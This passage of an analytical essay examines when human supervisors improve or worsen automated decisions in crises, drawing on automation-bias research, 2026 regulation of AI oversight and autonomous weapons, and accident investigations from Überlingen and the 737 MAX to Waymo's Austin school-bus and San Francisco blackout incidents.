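Taking control doesn't end the danger straight away, either. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled their own steering and speed, but the drivers had to watch the road throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the two vehicles came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five, measured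 by the time to a collision at their current speeds. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because braking takes time to stop a gap from shrinking, and nobody knows what the automation would have done. But a safety case that ends when the human takes control leaves out the second that follows, which may be the most dangerous.

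An earlier warning would help when the car can give one. The recommended warning time in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed is between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, this leaves about 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6 for the driver to respond sensibly. A car at 50 km/h covers 120 metres in that time. It can give that much notice of roadworks on its map, but it can't predict from 120 metres away that a cyclist is going to fall. Drivers may also treat very early warnings as false alarms.

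The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping reflects this difference. After the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it may begin stopping. If a collision is imminent, the car must carry out the emergency manoeuvre itself.

### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Other crises leave more time. A doctor reading a scan or an officer choosing a target may have minutes, so her judgement matters more than her reflexes. Automation bias can distort that judgement by leading her to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it.

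Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When it recommended something that accurate gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. In a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998), the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered signs of a fire that hadn't been there.

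Medical expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
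| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A course in using AI does not seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the doctors had taken such a course. Those who received advice from a language model with errors inserted by the researchers scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no such errors.

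In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly view images marked as enemies or civilians, then remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot disagreed with some of their choices at random. The volunteers reversed their decisions in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They weren't trained soldiers and nobody could die, so the reversal rate among real operators may be quite different. But the task was hard and uncertain, which is when a commander would most want an independent second opinion.

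Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or a machine. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. If the pattern also holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave an operator more inclined to overtrust AI than no course at all.

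People also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the systems gave so many irrelevant warnings. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may also dismiss the next one, even if it is correct.

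In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI's opinion as if it were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Access to the predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses. The researchers concluded that, unless someone could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

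### When a supervisor makes the result worse

Automation bias and its opposite would matter less if supervisors intervened at the right moments. Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases. A supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of those mistakes, but also spoils a fraction *f* of the machine's right choices. The error rate of the two together is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a supervisor corrects half of a machine's mistakes and spoils 1 per cent of its right choices. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, she cuts the error rate to 5.9 per cent. If it errs only 1 per cent of the time, she raises the error rate to about 1.5 per cent. She is equally competent in both cases, but the better machine gives her fewer mistakes to correct and more right choices to spoil.

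Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a normal curve, −0.23 means that the average combination scored at the 41st percentile of the better one working alone.

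The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If the human was better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better alone, adding a human made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
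| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while those who can barely spot a fake review have little idea when the AI is wrong about one.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations of humans and AI lost performance when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as most crises require. They seemed to gain when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

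The results varied widely between experiments, and classifying birds is very different from avoiding a cyclist. But having less time to think probably wouldn't make people better at choosing when to overrule a machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for studies and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone. In those, the human-AI combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 result is still striking because the two sets of studies barely overlap.

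In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the human and the AI had different parts of the task. In the earlier analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human heard the AI's advice and then made the final decision, which is also how people usually picture a human in the loop. The benefit of dividing the work is only a correlation so far, but it fits the formula, since a supervisor can't worsen decisions she doesn't make. A sensible division for the car might leave emergency braking to the software and let people decide whether the car should drive past a school at 8:30 in the morning.

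### The case for keeping a human in control

Laboratory scores leave out some of the best reasons for human control. One is that people know things the machine can't sense. An officer may realise that the vehicles on her screen belong to a wedding party because she knows the village and the date. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did better when they had information about the patient's history that the AI lacked. This advantage could shrink as engineers give machines more information, but it's hard to list in advance everything that might matter.

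Another reason to keep a human in the loop is mercy. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell recalled having an enemy soldier in his sights who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. The man was a legitimate target, so Arkin's ethical governor would not have prohibited the shot. A human who must approve each attack can refuse one that the rules permit. People can also be cruel when the rules forbid it, but a rule layer could block that cruelty while leaving a human free to show mercy.

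A human who approves an attack can also explain her decision to a court, which narrows the responsibility gap. And human supervisors protect against one error repeated across a fleet. Suppose a software update makes every car mistake cyclists lying in the road for litter, and the fleet meets 100 such cyclists in a year. If separate supervisors each have a 30 per cent chance of stepping in, they save about 30 of the cyclists, and their first reports could lead the manufacturer to withdraw the update. This works only if the supervisors see the road for themselves. If they watch a display on which the same software has drawn the cyclist as a bag, they will make the same mistake.

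These are good arguments when the human has time to use what she knows. An officer with ten minutes can ask about the wedding, but a driver with 0.9 seconds can't add much context or mercy. People could also guard against repeated errors without being in every loop, by reviewing a sample of the fleet's decisions each day and halting the cars if they found a dangerous pattern. Some cyclists might be hurt before anyone noticed, but the reviewers would have time to examine the decisions properly.

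### Oversight that protects the wrong people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. Green argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons the experiments suggest. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision, which stops people from asking whether the government should use the algorithm at all.

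Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using it, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and let the public review that case. His policies mostly concern slower decisions by public bodies, but the proposal seems even more appropriate for a crisis. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to take over would have to show that enough of them can do so in the time its cars allow. Based on the figures above, it could probably show this for roadworks but not for the cyclist.

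It's harder to say how often oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Green's evidence covers the content of the policies and how people perform, and some governments might have bought the same algorithms without any promise of oversight. In those cases, a weak safeguard could still be better than none if supervisors corrected more mistakes than they added.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers. She named this after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the people inside. She drew the idea from the history of accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

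An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gives her some support. Participants judged crashes in which a human and a car shared control and both failed to prevent the harm, and they blamed the car less than the human. That might be reasonable if the human had a fair chance to intervene, but it is clearly unfair to blame someone who had 0.9 seconds for a task that takes most people more than two.

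Elish's argument also weakens the claim that a human in the loop provides accountability. A court can always identify the person who pressed the button. But if she had 20 seconds per target and saw only the machine's conclusion, the victims would learn little from her conviction about why the attack happened, and the people who designed the arrangement could use it again with another operator.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

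The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that set priorities for emergency services or triage emergency patients.

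These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to the separate rules for approving vehicles, so it will have little effect on two of the main kinds of crisis choice.

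The list of duties is sensible, but the Act doesn't specify what share of a machine's mistakes an overseer has to catch. Knowing about automation bias may not protect overseers much, judging by the doctors who had taken a course and still followed bad advice. A hospital could give its staff training and a stop button and still have nobody who notices when the triage program is wrong.

US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. The Department of Defense directive, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise her judgment by choosing the area and hour in which a weapon may attack, and then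 let the machine select each target.

According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, officials approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. It describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this may not contradict the doctrine's account of future systems.

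The directive is due to change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. A defence department's own policy is far easier to change than a statute. Congress could make some requirements harder to change by putting them into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved such rules, but committee approval doesn't make them law.

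Existing guidelines don't guarantee much in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about 2021 guidelines that encourage continuous monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

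No treaty specifically requires human control of weapons. Countries discussed one in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

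The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what nearly all the others want. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability.

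Anews reports that the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The experiments give this approach some support. If a treaty required only that a human approve each attack, an operator could comply by agreeing with whatever the machine recommends, but states can apply a ban on unpredictable weapons before anyone has to decide in seconds.

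## Incidents that test human against machine decisions

The volunteers in the drone experiment knew that nobody would die if they gave in to the robot, whereas accident investigators study cases in which people did die or easily could have. Investigators can often reconstruct to the second what the machine and the people did, and determine which was right. They can then roughly estimate whether dividing the decision differently between them would have helped.

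### Two sets of orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner carried 69 people, most of them schoolchildren, and the cargo jet carried two pilots. Both aircraft had TCAS, the older collision avoidance system that ACAS X builds on. TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, so if one crew is advised to climb, the other is advised to descend. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its 2004 report.

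| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order and the Tupolev's crew confirms it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the cargo jet to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
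| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A cargo jet and a Tupolev passenger jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing all 71 people aboard. The cargo pilots had obeyed TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, which told them to descend. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had ordered.

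The TCAS advice was correct and would probably have kept the aircraft apart on its own. If the Tupolev had started to climb five seconds after the advice, at 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet in opposite directions by the time their paths crossed. The controller's order would probably have worked too, if it had been the only instruction. The collision happened about 1,100 feet below the original height, so if the cargo jet had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far beneath it.

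The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller over TCAS. Their manual described his instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his main phone line and the conflict warning on his display. Colleagues in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried repeatedly to call him. He also had no way of knowing what TCAS had advised, because the system didn't send this information to the ground.

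The most useful change came in 2003, when the International Civil Aviation Organization rewrote its rules so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. This priority makes sense because TCAS updates its advice every second and coordinates both aircraft. Engineers later improved the software so that it can more readily reverse one crew's advice if the other crew ignores theirs.

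In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide. Elish's account of the moral crumple zone fits the case well, because the controller, as the nearest human, took the blame for staffing and equipment he hadn't chosen.

### Software that pushed the nose down

A rule of always obeying the machine would have been no help to the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It worked like this:

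1. One of two sensors on the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If that angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down for up to ten seconds.
3. If the pilot used a switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and pushed again if the reading was still too high.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air jet took off with a wrongly calibrated sensor. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and flew safely to Jakarta. They didn't record this in the log. The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with another crew. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

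Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. So they apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Both crews were right that the nose should come up, and they had a way to stop MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and react within four seconds. In 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's tests of the fault hadn't included the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee's majority staff, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

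Investigators disagree about the second crew's role. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing speed and following existing procedures. The NTSB may be right, but a safety design is weak if it relies on a frightened crew to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and control their speed at low altitude.

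The other sensor was working in both accidents, so a better arrangement was possible. The redesign that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The new MCAS also pushes the nose down only once per event, and never harder than the pilot can overcome by pulling on the control column.

At Überlingen, TCAS had better information about the other aircraft than the Tupolev's crew did. MCAS had one bad reading and could act on it without checking other evidence already on board, while the pilots had other instruments and a view out of the window. Any rule about whether the human or the machine should prevail needs to account for which has better evidence.

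### Five missiles that didn't exist

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

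No official investigation of Petrov's decision has been published. The story became public in the 1990s through a retired general's memoirs and interviews with Petrov, so the details depend on the two men's memories. Petrov said that a real attack would hardly start with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radar showed nothing. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

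His doubt was reasonable even before he counted the missiles. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000 but never missed a real attack. Then an alarm would be real only about 1 per cent of the time. A machine could make that calculation too, but only if its designers gave it an accurate estimate of its own false alarm rate, and nobody had expected sunlight to cause false alarms.

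Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radar or rejected the alarm, so the common description of him as the man who saved the world overstates his power. Still, if the satellites had triggered a launch automatically, nobody would have had the chance to doubt them. Requiring two independent kinds of sensor to agree would also have prevented a launch, much as a second sensor would have stopped MCAS.

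### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat.

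The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, and one had linked it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the data to match that expectation.

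A fully automatic ship might not have done better. Radar can measure a climb but can't detect passengers, and an automatic system might have fired at anything that ignored radio warnings. More modest automation would have helped, such as software that compared the spoken report of a descent with the recorded altitude and warned the captain that they conflicted. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended the simpler step of showing an aircraft's altitude on the large displays so that nobody had to read it from a small panel and call it out.

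The International Civil Aviation Organization noted in its investigation that the US warships couldn't listen to civilian air traffic control. If they could have, the captain might have heard flight 655's pilots talking to controllers like any other airline crew.

### Patriots that fired on friends

Petrov and the captain of the *Vincennes* had to judge what a machine had detected, while crews of the Patriot, a US air defence system that can fire by itself, mostly had to decide whether to stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado, killing both its crew, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

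In the Tornado's case, the system classified the returning jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But waiting would have put the crew's own lives at risk if the missile had been real.

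Paul Scharre describes the second case in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The system displayed what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to shoot. Because the system was in automatic mode, its human supervisors had unintentionally given it permission to fire, and it did. A separate command to fire would have given somebody another chance to question the track.

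A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained crews to trust its software. The design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, apparently successfully. If one friendly flight in 10,000 looked like a missile, about four friendly aircraft would appear on the crews' screens as missiles alongside the nine real ones, making up nearly a third of the total. An operator who trusted the software because it classified nearly every target correctly would still be wrong far too often.

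### A supervisor in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board published the sequence of events in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
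| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label changes several times, and with each change the software discards her earlier movements |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber had added the pause because the software raised so many false alarms. It was supposed to give the car time to check the hazard, or the supervisor time to take over, but the car didn't alert the supervisor until the pause was over. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph rather than 39.

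The NTSB found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and supervision among the contributing factors. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also lists state and federal policies on testing among the issues the agency examined.

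Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one the previous autumn. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while the car drove itself. Volvo's simulations found that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. This simpler system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg without a supervisor's help. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

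### A question about a school bus

Waymo's cars have no supervisor inside. If one is unsure about something, it can ask for remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a human elsewhere who does not drive it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.
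2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three vehicles with human drivers passed the bus.
4. The Waymo car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human driver passed the bus, and then the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had been right to stop, while five human drivers and the agent made the wrong decision. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no, or the probable cause of the incident.

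The car could have given the answer less weight. Suppose its own software was 95 per cent confident that the signals were active, that agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of the software's. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would still be about 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a "No" from a reliable person might not be enough. Waiting takes a minute or so, while passing could kill a child, so a sensible rule would let one agent keep the car stationary but require stronger evidence to send it past the bus. The car would then sometimes wait behind a bus with faulty lights, which seems acceptable.

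In Austin, the cars also made mistakes without an agent's input. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its way.

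Two sensible rules had conflicted and the cars had followed the wrong one, much as in the smart home that wouldn't evacuate its residents. Waymo first recorded the fault on 22 September. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November to prioritise staying stopped for a bus, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

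The Austin school district asked people at Waymo to step in earlier, by stopping the cars during the hours when children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the federal regulator, Topka (2025) noted that the district had documented 19 violations and asked whether Waymo had complied. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that, according to the district, the company refused. Such a pause would have prevented the January incident without anyone in another state having to interpret a flashing light, although some passengers would have had to travel another way.

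The software fix wasn't enough. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March 2026. Reuters reported that in November NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and isn't a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

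The number of later incidents that involved a remote agent isn't public. If most did, Waymo should change what an agent's answer can authorise. If most didn't, the software still needs work, and retraining the agents would achieve little.

### Every car asking at once

An agent's answer can also come too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply.

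Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual number, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm to say a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

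Waymo recorded 1,593 robotaxi stops of at least two minutes, some of them due to ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in about 63 cases. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because only 829 operated in the affected area and a car could stop more than once.

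The harm to emergency services is a better measure of the failure than the number of stops. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's emergency line, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars nationwide and, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. They would mostly keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue would grow by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars would be waiting, and the next request would take almost a minute and a half to reach an agent. An arrangement that works on an ordinary day can therefore fail quite suddenly when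 the same problem causes every car to request help.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day and that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. The cars seem to have been right about most intersections, so many of the checks may have been unnecessary. William Riggs, who had defended the Waymo car in Santa Monica, told CBS News that less human involvement would have been safer. He said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators required one.

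In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings instead called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Her proposal is compatible with Riggs's because fewer routine requests from cars leave more remote agents free to help a car that is blocking a fire engine.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims if it just pauses in an active lane while waiting for help, where a human driver wouldn't. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might not clear a jam by answering requests in the order they arrived, and may need to free the car at the front first.

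Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems largely right, because the lights had been failing for about five hours before the requests surged, which gave managers enough time to send the cars information about the blackout or reduce the service. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often.

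These changes help more with blackouts than with other unusual events. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis stalled again, this time among more than 100,000 people who had come to watch the city's fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo disruptions* reports that removing some of the cars took three to four hours because tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. The mayor asked the state to require companies to show in tests that their cars can handle large public events. Since the start of that month, state law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds.

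### The cases nobody investigates

Counting these incidents can't show whether humans or machines make better decisions. Suppose pilots ignore collision advice 1,000 times. In 900 cases the advice is unnecessary, in 99 the pilots are lucky, and in one case two aircraft collide. Investigators write a long report about the collision, and hardly anyone hears about the other cases. Readers can learn from the report how ignoring the advice led to the collision, but not that this happens once in every 1,000 times pilots ignore it.

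Petrov is famous because he was right, which makes his case a biased example of human judgment. An officer who rejected every alarm without looking would also have been right that night and ever since, because no nuclear attack has come. Rejecting false alarms was also fairly routine. In 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had produced nearly 150 false indications of a missile attack in 18 months. People caught all of them, usually in much less dramatic circumstances.

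Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, and points out that the Austin school district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars are much worse than people, perhaps ten times worse, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

Whether Waymo's cars or human drivers do worse around stopped school buses depends on how often each meets one. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports 23 Waymo violations in Austin by late January, about halfway through the school year. At the old rate, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in that time. Waymo's cars did worse than people if they made up less than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If human violations have since halved, as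 they may have under the district's camera enforcement, that figure rises to about one in 100. Neither side has published the actual share.

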